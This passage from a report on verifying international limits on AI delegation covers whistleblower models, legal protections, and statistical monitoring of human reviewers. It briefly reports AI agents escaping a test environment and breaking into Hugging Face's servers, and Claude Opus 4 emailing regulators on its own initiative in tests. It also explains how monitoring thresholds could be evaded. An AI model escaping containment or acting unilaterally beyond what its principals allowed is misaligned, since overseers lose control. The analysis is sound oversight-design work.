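- the Tuskegee study, in which health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, with up to 6,700 people for 25 years
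- misleading forensic work at the FBI, with up to 500 people for six years

He assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did, and calculated the implied leak rate. The rates ranged from 0.0004% to 0.0245% per person per year. He meant them as lower bounds, since he counted whole workforces as if everyone had known. In the formula above, his rates give much lower chances of detection than the 0.5% example.

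| Insiders | *p* = 0.5% | Grimes's highest rate | Grimes's lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% | 22% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 39% | 2.4% | 0.04% |
| 10 | 5% | 0.2% | 0.004% |

The Soviet case suggests that the low rates are realistic for a closed state. If 5,000 people knew about the programme during its first 14 years under the ban, that is 70,000 person-years in which someone could have reported it. At an annual rate of 0.001% per person, there was an even chance that nobody would report it in those 14 years, while at 0.5% somebody would almost certainly have done so in the first year.

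### Problems with the estimate

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes could sample only secrets that came out, which makes leaks look more common than they are. Using staff totals as the number of people who knew a secret has the opposite effect. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, notes that only hundreds or even tens of people may have known about the NSA programme. If 300 knew instead of 30,000, the leak rate for that case rises a hundredfold, to about 0.04%.

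Grimes also made a mathematical error that matters for delegation because it affects shrinking groups. His curves show the chance that a secret has been exposed falling as conspirators die, which is impossible because an exposed secret stays exposed. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), a comment on the journal's website, explained the mistake. Grimes accepted the point and replied that his conclusions relied on groups of constant size.

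The correct method adds up the years in which each person could have talked. Suppose an office has 100 insiders in the first year, then 50, 25, 12 and 6, for a total of 193 person-years. With *p* at 0.5%, the chance of a report within five years is 62%. If all 100 had stayed, it would be 92%. Grimes's method would use only the final six people and give 14%. Most of the chance comes in the early years, so a Verifier should start listening to staff before an office automates.

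The independence assumption is harder to correct. Colleagues share a culture, watch one another and see what happens to the first person who complains. Suppose there is a 50% chance that each insider in an organisation reports with probability 1% a year, and a 50% chance that nobody there ever reports. The average probability is still 0.5%, but the chance that at least one of 1,000 insiders reports within a year falls from 99% to 50%, because adding people does not help in an organisation where nobody dares to speak. Grimes acknowledges that his model leaves out how insiders affect one another.

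Grimes also assumes that a single leak is enough to expose a secret. Hagen disputes this using two of Grimes's own cases. An AT&T technician described the company's cooperation with the NSA in 2006, seven years before Snowden, and two NSA employees also raised concerns, but little changed until Snowden produced documents. A group that included a Black employee of the health service wrote to two leading newspapers about the Tuskegee study, and nothing happened. A caseworker who says that her colleagues never read the files could also be ignored, unless inspectors can check her claim against screen logs or with seeded cases.

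### Who remains, and what they know

Large AI projects still have many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not including most of the people who built and maintained the data centres. They expect automation to reduce these numbers, although leaders, maintenance workers and people who oversee AI systems may remain.

As staff are cut, a manager who plans to break an agreement will keep the people she trusts and dismiss those who ask questions, so *p* may fall along with *N*. Some of those who stay may also be unaware of the violation. For example, ten reviewers who each see a finished recommendation may believe they make the decisions, and may not know that another program has already removed the cases on which they would have disagreed. The engineer who set up that program and the manager who asked for it may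 be the only people who know.

People who lose their jobs to automation are a new group of witnesses. They know how the office worked before the change, may have trained the system that replaced them, and no longer depend on the employer for promotion. But they may hold a grudge, and they cannot describe what happened after they left. Inspectors could interview everyone who leaves a declared office and compare their accounts with the declaration. Suppliers' staff can also help, since the company that installed a decision system may still employ its engineers after the customer has dismissed its caseworkers.

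### Private visits and protected reports

An employee under surveillance cannot safely report anything by phone or email, even with encryption, because the employer may control the device or have a camera behind her. Baker and colleagues propose that she report in person at a building the Verifier has secured. Visits would look suspicious if only whistleblowers made them, so the Prover would have to send all the relevant employees regularly, for the same length of time. The benefits office in the sample declaration has 25 decision-makers, so half-hour quarterly visits would take 50 hours of staff time a year.

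The Verifier can ask an employee to check the parts of the declaration that concern her own work, even if she doesn't know of any violation. If it states that caseworkers decided 610 cases in October without any AI output, and she has not seen such a case for a year, she has found a discrepancy. For secret declarations, Baker and colleagues suggest that she read the entries on a computer guarded by representatives of both sides, with a screen only she can see. The Verifier then learns whether the entries match her experience but doesn't see them, and her employer can't see which ones she checked.

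The Prover could send impostors to the interviews or coach its staff. The Verifier can check interviewees against public records and test whether they know what someone in their job should. An impostor could also report the deception. Both sides would agree beforehand on what employees may disclose, so that the interviews are not used to collect trade secrets. Baker and colleagues doubt that these measures would catch a determined state that confines the violation to a few loyal people.

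They also suggest rewarding whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does by paying them 10–30% of the fines their information helps collect. Paying only for claims that inspectors confirm would discourage invented ones. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, left rewards out of its draft treaty because states may see them as paying citizens to defect (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*).

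Article 10 of the draft protects employees, contractors, officials and suppliers who report violations in good faith, along with their at-risk relatives and close associates. It forbids retaliation, including dismissal, blacklisting and imprisonment, and cancels any confidentiality agreement that would prevent a report. States would maintain confidential channels, with an anonymous option, and offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, travel documents and safe transit. Mistreating a whistleblower would itself violate the treaty. Scher and colleagues included these protections partly because international nuclear safeguards lack them.

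The draft concerns AI training and research, but most of the article would also fit a limit on delegation. Its interview rules would fit less well. American and Chinese officials would question each other's researchers, and a researcher's own government could supervise the interview to prevent misconduct. This supervision would protect secrets, but it would also make it dangerous for the researcher to reveal a violation.

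UN inspectors faced this problem in Iraq. From November 2002 they had the right to interview Iraqis without an official present, and to take them and their families abroad for the interviews, but many scientists insisted on a witness or a tape recorder. A private interview can make a person look disloyal, and a right to leave the country does not protect relatives who stay behind. Routine visits for everyone reduce the first danger, because attending is then no sign of disloyalty.

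### Rotation and a minimum number of posts

Rotating reviewers increases the number of people who know how an office works without adding any posts. Suppose each person who knows of a violation has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in any given year. If the same ten reviewers stay for five years, they have 50 person-years and a 22% chance of producing at least one report. If ten new reviewers replace them every year, and former reviewers can still report what they saw, the total is 10 + 20 + 30 + 40 + 50 = 150 person-years and the chance is 53%. A new reviewer may also question habits that her colleagues have stopped noticing. But reviewers who move every year may never learn to recognise the AI's mistakes, so frequent rotation could weaken the human control it is supposed to protect. An armed force would also object that every rotation spreads its secrets further.

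An agreement could require a minimum number of human posts, for example one reviewer for every 20 decisions a day. These reviewers would have time to examine cases and would also see how the office handled them. The agreement would have to specify their access and duties too, or a ministry could fill the posts with people who have nothing to do. At least some reviewers should be able to see how the software selects and orders cases.

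Minimum staffing cannot replace other checks. If each insider has a 0.5% chance of reporting within a year, a 90% chance of at least one report would require about 460 insiders, far more than most command posts or company boards could have. Making it safer to report works as well as adding people. If protection raised each insider's chance of reporting to 5%, ten insiders would provide a 40% chance of a report, about the same as 100 unprotected ones.

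### What the law protects in 2026

Existing laws protect some AI whistleblowers, but lawmakers did not write them for agreements between rivals.

Scher and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act extends the general whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act. The extension has applied since August 2026. The general rules forbid retaliation and require employers with at least 50 workers to provide an internal reporting channel. They do not cover classified information, and the AI Act excludes military systems, so an officer who reports that software is choosing targets would get little help from either.

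California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents at developers of the most advanced models, if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reports. An engineer outside those safety roles, or a bank employee who reports that software decides every loan, would have to rely on California's more general rules for people who report lawbreaking.

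Federal protection for American whistleblowers depends mostly on what they report. An employee of a listed company who reports a fraud on investors has strong rights, while someone who reports a dangerous but lawful use of AI may have none. Senators introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to fill that gap.

An employee who takes secrets to a foreign inspector may be committing a crime under her country's law. A delegation agreement would have to require each party to legalize such reports to the agreed body.

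### The OpenAI dismissals

A dispute at OpenAI shows what can go wrong when a company invites in an outside evaluator but disagrees with its own employees about what they may say. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published its report in late August.

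In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It denied that the dismissals concerned safety or speaking out, but gave no further details.

The researchers accuse OpenAI of putting its corporate interests first. Korbak wrote that the company told him it dismissed him for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. In their letter, the researchers say he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They fear that the company's messages about the dismissals have discouraged others from disagreeing openly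 about safety. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside the company.

The public evidence does not show who is right. A company can have good reason to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, but it could also use a charge of mishandling "sensitive information" to remove someone who told an evaluator something embarrassing. Baker and colleagues propose limits that both sides would write down before any interview. An outsider could compare such limits with what Korbak said to METR. An agreement could also require a neutral panel to review any dismissal that followed contact with inspectors. Without one, colleagues may decide that silence is safer, whatever the real reason for the dismissal. If each insider's yearly chance of reporting fell from 0.5% to 0.25%, the chance of at least one report a year from 100 insiders would fall from 39% to 22%.

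### AI systems that report violations

AI systems that replace human witnesses might also report violations in their place. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of requiring developers to train automated AI engineers to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. These systems would be doing the organisation's ordinary work, whereas both parties would commission an AI inspector to read an archive.

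Some models have reported wrongdoing in tests without being asked. In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Opus 4 sometimes emailed regulators or journalists when it found evidence of serious fraud in a simulated company. It did this when it had tools such as email and its instructions encouraged it to act boldly. Anthropic warned that the model could make mistakes if it saw incomplete or misleading information. *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, a November 2025 study, staged misconduct for models from several developers and found that their reporting rates varied widely. Models reported more often when their instructions encouraged moral behaviour, and less often when the task was complex or they had a detailed workflow.

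Those results are discouraging for verification because automated office work usually consists of detailed workflows, and the organisation that might be cheating writes the instructions. Models released since then may behave differently, so the parties would have to test each new one.

The case for relying on AI reporters is that they see work that people no longer see. A model that handles every benefit claim can tell whether a caseworker ever changes its recommendation, and it has no career or family to threaten. The parties could also train it to report in a fixed, narrow form that reveals few secrets.

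One objection is that copies of a model share the same blind spots, so a thousand of them may add little more than one witness. A model that wrongly reported one decision in 1,000 would also falsely accuse the sample benefits agency about four times a month. A rival could plant false evidence for the model to find, and staff who expect the model to report them may stop giving it the information it needs. It would be safer to send the model's reports to human inspectors, who would look for other evidence before accusing anyone.

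The most serious weakness is that the party under suspicion runs the system and can retrain the model, disconnect it from the inspectors or use another model for the secret work. Baker and colleagues reply that a person would have to remove the reporting behaviour or decide not to install it, and that this person could become a whistleblower. But this might take only one engineer, and an engineer with a 0.5% chance of reporting it each year would take 200 years on average to do so.

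## How much verification is enough when cheating is gradual

Every method of checking a delegation limit will miss some violations, so the parties have to decide how much undetected cheating they can accept. Harack and colleagues treat this as a political choice and note that no agreement has ever been perfectly verifiable. They warn that checks on people may give much less certainty than checks on hardware, because inspectors cannot scale up oversight of staff in the same way. Arms negotiators settled for adequate verification, under which inspectors must detect the violations that matter early enough for the parties to respond, but may miss others. This standard works better for a distinct violation, such as hiding a missile, than for a gradual one, such as an office relying on AI a little more each month.

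### "Adequate" and "effective" verification

In 1977 the US Congress required "adequate verification" for arms control agreements. *The politics of verification*, a 1985 study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), recounts that the Senate preferred "adequate" to the House's "effective" because it thought "adequate" was less ambiguous. Under Presidents Nixon, Ford and Carter, a treaty met the standard if American intelligence could detect any Soviet cheating that posed a significant military risk in time for the United States to respond.

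Defense Secretary Harold Brown defended the SALT II treaty of 1979, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, by arguing that a cheater would face a "double bind". Cheating small enough to stay hidden would not be worth the political risk, and cheating large enough to matter would be detected in time. Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), a paper from Ohio State University, supported this with a calculation. A new missile has to go through development, testing, production and deployment. Even if the United States had only a 50% chance of noticing the missile at each stage, the chance of missing it at all four would be 6%.

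Critics objected that small violations also matter. Some argued that a party that tolerates them loses credibility when it objects to large ones. The Reagan administration replaced the standard of "adequate" verification with "effective" verification, and Reagan's first arms control director, Eugene Rostow, wanted verification to reduce ambiguous situations as well as detect threats. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* attacked the older assumption that minor cheating was irrelevant, citing the Soviet SS-25 missile as a serious violation that nobody had deterred.

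Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, gave the best-known definition of effective verification in 1988, when the Senate was considering the INF Treaty, which banned intermediate-range missiles. By his definition, the United States had to be able to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. The word "effective" was new, but the standard was close to that of the 1970s. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added that inspectors should also be able to detect patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk. A limit on delegation to AI would depend heavily on the ability to detect such patterns.

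### Eight kilograms of plutonium

The IAEA, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, defines both "significant" and "in time" numerically. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. For plutonium it is 8 kg, compared with about 6 kg in the Nagasaki bomb.

The IAEA's time limit for detection is about as long as a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts, according to the agency rule quoted in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. The agency estimates that this takes seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors therefore need to check a store of plutonium metal far more often than a pool of used fuel.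 According to FDD (2017), a Washington think tank, the agency in practice gives more weight to the quantity goal than to timeliness.

A few kinds of delegation would fit this approach. Giving an AI system the power to launch nuclear missiles is a single act of obvious importance, so the parties could treat one such act as significant. But if a benefits agency lets AI decide one housing claim without human review, this has no effect on a rival state, and the thousandth claim matters no more than the first. The harm accumulates as staff stop checking the AI's work and eventually lose the ability to check it. No particular number of unreviewed decisions marks the point at which this happens, and how much a given number matters depends on the office, since it could be trivial for parking fines but disastrous for military targeting.

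The parties could still agree on a threshold. A former Senate intelligence staff member, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy (2020), argues that the INF and first START treaties were verifiable because negotiators matched their central limits to what the United States could monitor. A delegation agreement could similarly set limits on what inspectors can measure, for example by requiring reviewers to catch at least 70% of planted errors. The figure would be somewhat arbitrary, but it would give both sides the same definition of a serious failure.

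### Abrupt and protracted diversion

Nuclear inspectors also have to detect gradual cheating. The IAEA distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a state removes a significant quantity of nuclear material at once, from protracted diversion, in which it takes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity.

To look for missing material, accountants compare what a plant should contain with what it does contain:

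material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg and ships 790 kg. It should have 210 kg left, but measures only 206 kg. The missing 4 kg may be a measuring error. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1% at a plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel. On 800 kg, that is 8 kg, or one significant quantity. A state that stole 8 kg every year would stay within the normal error.

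Adding up the measurements over several years makes such a theft easier to detect. After ten years the state has taken 80 kg. If the measuring errors are independent from year to year, they partly cancel, and the uncertainty in the total is about 25 kg, or 8 kg times the square root of ten. The loss is then more than three times the uncertainty. But a scale that always reads slightly low would produce the same pattern as theft, because its errors add up instead of cancelling.

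The cumulative-sum test, which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for factory quality control, makes this idea into an alarm. Nuclear accountants later adapted it. Let *b* be the baseline, *x*<sub>t</sub> the result in period *t*, and *k* an allowance for ordinary dips. The running sum is

*S*<sub>t</sub> = max(0, *S*<sub>t−1</sub> + *b* − *x*<sub>t</sub> − *k*),

and the alarm sounds when it exceeds a chosen level *h*. The sum never falls below zero, so a party cannot build up credit with good results and spend it on cheating later.

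### A decline of one point a quarter

The same test can track human review. Suppose reviewers caught 80% of planted errors when the agreement began, and inspectors plant 400 errors every quarter. The standard error, the typical size of chance variation in the result, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02,

or two percentage points. Now suppose the reviewers' true detection rate falls by one point a quarter. The difference between two successive results has a standard error of 2.8 points, so inspectors who compare each quarter with the last cannot see the decline. After eight quarters the rate is 72%, four standard errors below the baseline. Chance alone would produce so low a result only about once in 30,000 quarters.

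Here is how the eight quarters might look, with invented results that include some random variation. The allowance is one point and the alarm level is eight.

| Quarter | Errors caught | Change from previous quarter | Shortfall from 80% | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | – | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 77% | −4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 78% | +1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 75% | −3 | 5 | 7 |
| 5 | 77% | +2 | 3 | 9 (alarm) |
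| 6 | 73% | −4 | 7 | 15 |
| 7 | 74% | +1 | 6 | 20 |
| 8 | 71% | −3 | 9 | 28 |

The alarm sounds in the fifth quarter even though the reviewers did better than in the fourth. No change from one quarter to the next is large enough to stand out.

The test works only if the baseline stays fixed. If the parties reset it every year to the latest result, they would accept a drop of about four percentage points each time. After five years the reviewers would be catching 60% of errors, and inspectors would still be comparing that rate only with the previous year's.

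The parties also need to measure the baseline accurately. A single quarter of 400 cases could easily give 82% when the true rate is 80%. Honest reviewers would then appear two points short every quarter and would set off a false alarm after about two years on average. Using 4,000 cases for the baseline would cut its error to about 0.6 points. The planted errors must also stay equally difficult, because reviewers would seem less attentive if the errors got harder, and a real decline in attention would be hidden if they got easier. Inspectors could keep a sealed stock of cases from the first year and mix some into each later test.

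### The price in delay and false alarms

With these settings, an office whose reviewers stay at 80% would set off a false alarm about once in 84 years, so inspectors who monitored 300 such offices would get three or four false alarms a year. If they halved the alarm level to four points, they would be warned of a steady decline roughly one quarter earlier, but they would get about 30 false alarms a year.

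A simpler test compares only the latest quarter's result with the fixed baseline. If this test and the cumulative sum have the same rate of false alarms, both take about five quarters to detect a fall of one percentage point a quarter. The cumulative sum is much better at detecting a small fall that lasts. If the rate drops to 78% and stays there, the cumulative sum takes about eight quarters on average to detect the change, while the simpler test takes about 25.

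A party that knows the settings can let its reviewers slip by just under one point and probably avoid an alarm for many years. But with a fixed baseline it can do this only once, so by setting the allowance, both parties decide how much decline to tolerate.

Small units are a more serious problem. If only one in 200 decisions can be a planted error, an office would have to make 80,000 decisions a quarter to hide 400 planted errors. A command post that can absorb only 20 planted cases a quarter has a standard error of nine points, so even the full eight-point fall would look like chance. Inspectors could pool the results of 20 command posts, but the average might then hide a bad result at one of them.

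### When a party can no longer comply

A state that builds too many missiles can destroy the extra ones, but an agency that has let its skilled staff go may be unable to restore human control once the violation is detected. Suppose a benefits office began with 100 experienced caseworkers, each able to train two replacements a year. If 50 remain when the violation is detected, they can restore the full number in six months. If only ten remain, it will take them four and a half years. The IAEA times its inspections by how quickly a state could make a bomb. For delegation, a sensible deadline for detecting a violation would be the point after which the party could no longer return to compliance within an agreed period.

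Inspectors therefore need warning before reviewers start missing errors. An office that stops hiring trainees may perform well for years, until its experienced staff retire. The agreement could set minimums for the number of trainees and for the number of people who have decided cases without AI in the past year. It could also require regular days with the AI switched off, to catch a loss of skill like the Polish doctors'. These indicators show only that people could take control, since an office can keep 100 capable caseworkers and still have them approve whatever the AI recommends.

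A party that has lost its staff also has a bargaining advantage. Threats cannot make it comply immediately, so its rival must either wait or end the agreement. The parties could reduce this advantage by agreeing in advance that an office without enough reviewers must make fewer decisions until it has them. That might work for export licences, where delay is tolerable, but a city cannot stop paying housing benefit for four years.

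### After detection

Detection deters a party only if it fears what will follow. Iklé made this point in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a study for the RAND Corporation, and raised it more famously in a January 1961 article, "After Detection—What?" *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts 2001) explains that Iklé distinguished restorative measures, which return the injured country to the military position it would have had without the agreement, from punitive ones, which leave the violator worse off. Restorative measures deter weakly. Iklé summed them up as "heads you lose, tails we're even", because a cheat gains if nobody notices and loses nothing if somebody does.

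A purely restorative response makes the penalty *F* close to zero in the inequality for compliance, (*p* − *q*) × *F* ≥ *g*. Even inspectors who caught every cheat would then fail to deter a party that expected to gain from cheating.

Restoring the balance by responding in kind would also defeat the purpose of a delegation limit. If one country lets AI run its targeting and its rival does the same, neither has a military advantage, but people have lost control on both sides. A penalty would have to deprive the violator of something other than its rival's restraint, such as access to advanced chips, trade benefits or a deposit held by a third country.

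Punishment also requires countries willing to impose it. Iklé thought that countries wanting to deter violations had to be ready to spend more on defence and risk more intense military competition. Roberts adds that in agreements with many members, most have little reason to act when a violation does not threaten them. Middle Eastern members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, showed little interest in making North Korea comply. A slow loss of human control in one country's ministries would probably attract even less attention. Ifft, a former American arms negotiator, says effective response is probably the weakest aspect of verification systems.

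### Small steps and graduated responses

The economist Thomas Schelling described in *Arms and Influence* (1966) how small encroachments wear down a rule. A child told not to go in the water sits on the bank and puts his feet in. If his parents accept that, he stands up, then wades deeper, and soon they are calling to him not to swim out of sight. No single step seems worth a confrontation. An agency could likewise go from letting AI sort its cases, to letting it draft decisions, to letting it decide the easy ones.

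A threat to end the whole agreement over one of these steps is hard to believe. In an earlier essay, Schelling suggested dividing a large threat into a series of smaller ones, so that carrying out the first few makes the rest credible. The Mershon Center paper listed several modest responses to suspicious Soviet behaviour, including a warning, consultations, a demand for correction and a limited reciprocal violation. For a delegation limit, the steps might be:

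1. After an alarm, inspectors plant 1,600 errors in the next quarter instead of 400. This cuts the standard error to one point, which is usually enough to tell a false alarm from a fall to 75%.
2. If the fall is real, the party explains it to a joint commission and opens the office's staffing records.
3. It gets a deadline to hire reviewers or reduce the number of decisions.
4. If it misses the deadline, it loses part of its deposit, and the loss grows each quarter.
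5. Its rival may suspend the limit for the same class of decision, and eventually for all of them.

Early pressure has sometimes worked. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the Soviet Union stopped expanding its concealment of weapons activities after the United States pursued the matter vigorously in the two countries' Standing Consultative Commission. The existing concealment continued. A dispute over a forbidden Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk took much longer to resolve. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (2018) dates it from 1983 to 1993. Moscow admitted the violation only in 1989.

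The INF Treaty shows the danger of stopping inspections once the banned weapons are gone. The Foreign Service Journal (2020) notes that on-site inspections ended in May 2001, ten years after the two sides had eliminated the banned missiles. American officials became aware of a Russian violation after 2010, and the United States withdrew in August 2019. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* reports that analysts warned that withdrawing from arms control agreements could harm American security by removing all limits on Russia's nuclear forces. A limit on delegating authority to AI has no comparable end point, because an office that complies this year can still automate its decisions next year.

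### When suspicion ends the agreement

Strict monitoring can also damage an agreement that both sides are keeping. The SIPRI study gives an example in which satellites look into randomly chosen missile shelters, and the same count can support the view that a rival is complying or that it is cheating. Reviewers' scores would have this problem too. A result of 78% is about equally likely whether the true rate is still 80% or has fallen to 76%. A government that trusts its rival will attribute the result to normal variation, while a suspicious one will take it as the start of a decline.

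More observation does not necessarily help. SIPRI describes an experiment in which supervisors could watch one student worker closely but not another. Both produced the same amount, yet the supervisors judged the worker they had hardly watched more trustworthy, apparently because the other might have worked only when watched. For the same reason, governments could give little credit to good test results from a rival's reviewers.

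No evidence can reassure a party that is suspicious enough. SIPRI quotes a saying from the American debate: "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." This is true by definition of any rival, honest or not, so it isn't evidence of cheating. Agreeing on the alarm level and the responses in advance would leave governments less room for such reasoning, since they would have to act on the agreed numbers. Making the first response to an alarm a larger test instead of an accusation would also protect honest parties.

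### Is weak verification better than none?

At a U.S. House hearing on the INF Treaty, one witness argued that violations are easier to expose, counter and reverse inside a treaty than outside it. Even imperfect inspections let each side see some of what the other is doing and bring officials into regular contact. Roberts observes that arms agreements have secured a good deal of compliance from many states, although some signed intending to cheat.

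Dodge (2026) takes the opposite side in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*. The book's foreword argues that for a century Americans have expected other parties to keep their word, with predictably bad results for the United States. On this view, a weakly verified agreement restrains the law-abiding party and rewards the less scrupulous one. The objection applies strongly to delegation, because a government with independent courts and a free press would find it harder to hide automated decisions than one without them.

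Which argument is stronger depends partly on how much the parties trust each other at the start. A weak check can make cooperation possible between parties that nearly trust each other, but it does little for those that don't. In the earlier example, a state was willing to comply if it thought its rival was at least two-thirds likely to comply. Imagine 100 possible rivals, of which 60 comply and 40 cheat. If inspectors catch only ten of the cheats and never accuse an honest rival, 90 rivals pass, and 60 of those, or two-thirds, comply. Catching a quarter of the cheats is therefore just enough. If only 40 of the 100 comply, inspectors have to catch 40 of the 60 cheats to give the state the same confidence.

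Weak verification is most harmful when a party overestimates it. If the state believes that inspectors catch a quarter of cheats when they catch none, it will comply after a clean report, even though the chance that its rival is complying is still only 60%. The parties can guard against this by testing the inspectors. Each side could secretly have a few of its own offices approve everything the AI recommends for a month, with the details sealed in advance, and then count how many of those offices the inspectors find.

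Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, proposed that countries with little trust in each other begin with small arms cuts and light inspection. Inspection would increase as their arsenals shrank, because a few hidden weapons would then be more dangerous. SIPRI points out that arsenals grew after 1961 and demands for inspection grew too, so Wiesner underestimated how suspicion changes with the arms race. Starting small still makes sense for delegation. The parties could first limit AI's authority over export licences, where a missed violation would do little harm, and learn how often their inspectors fail before extending the limit to more serious decisions.
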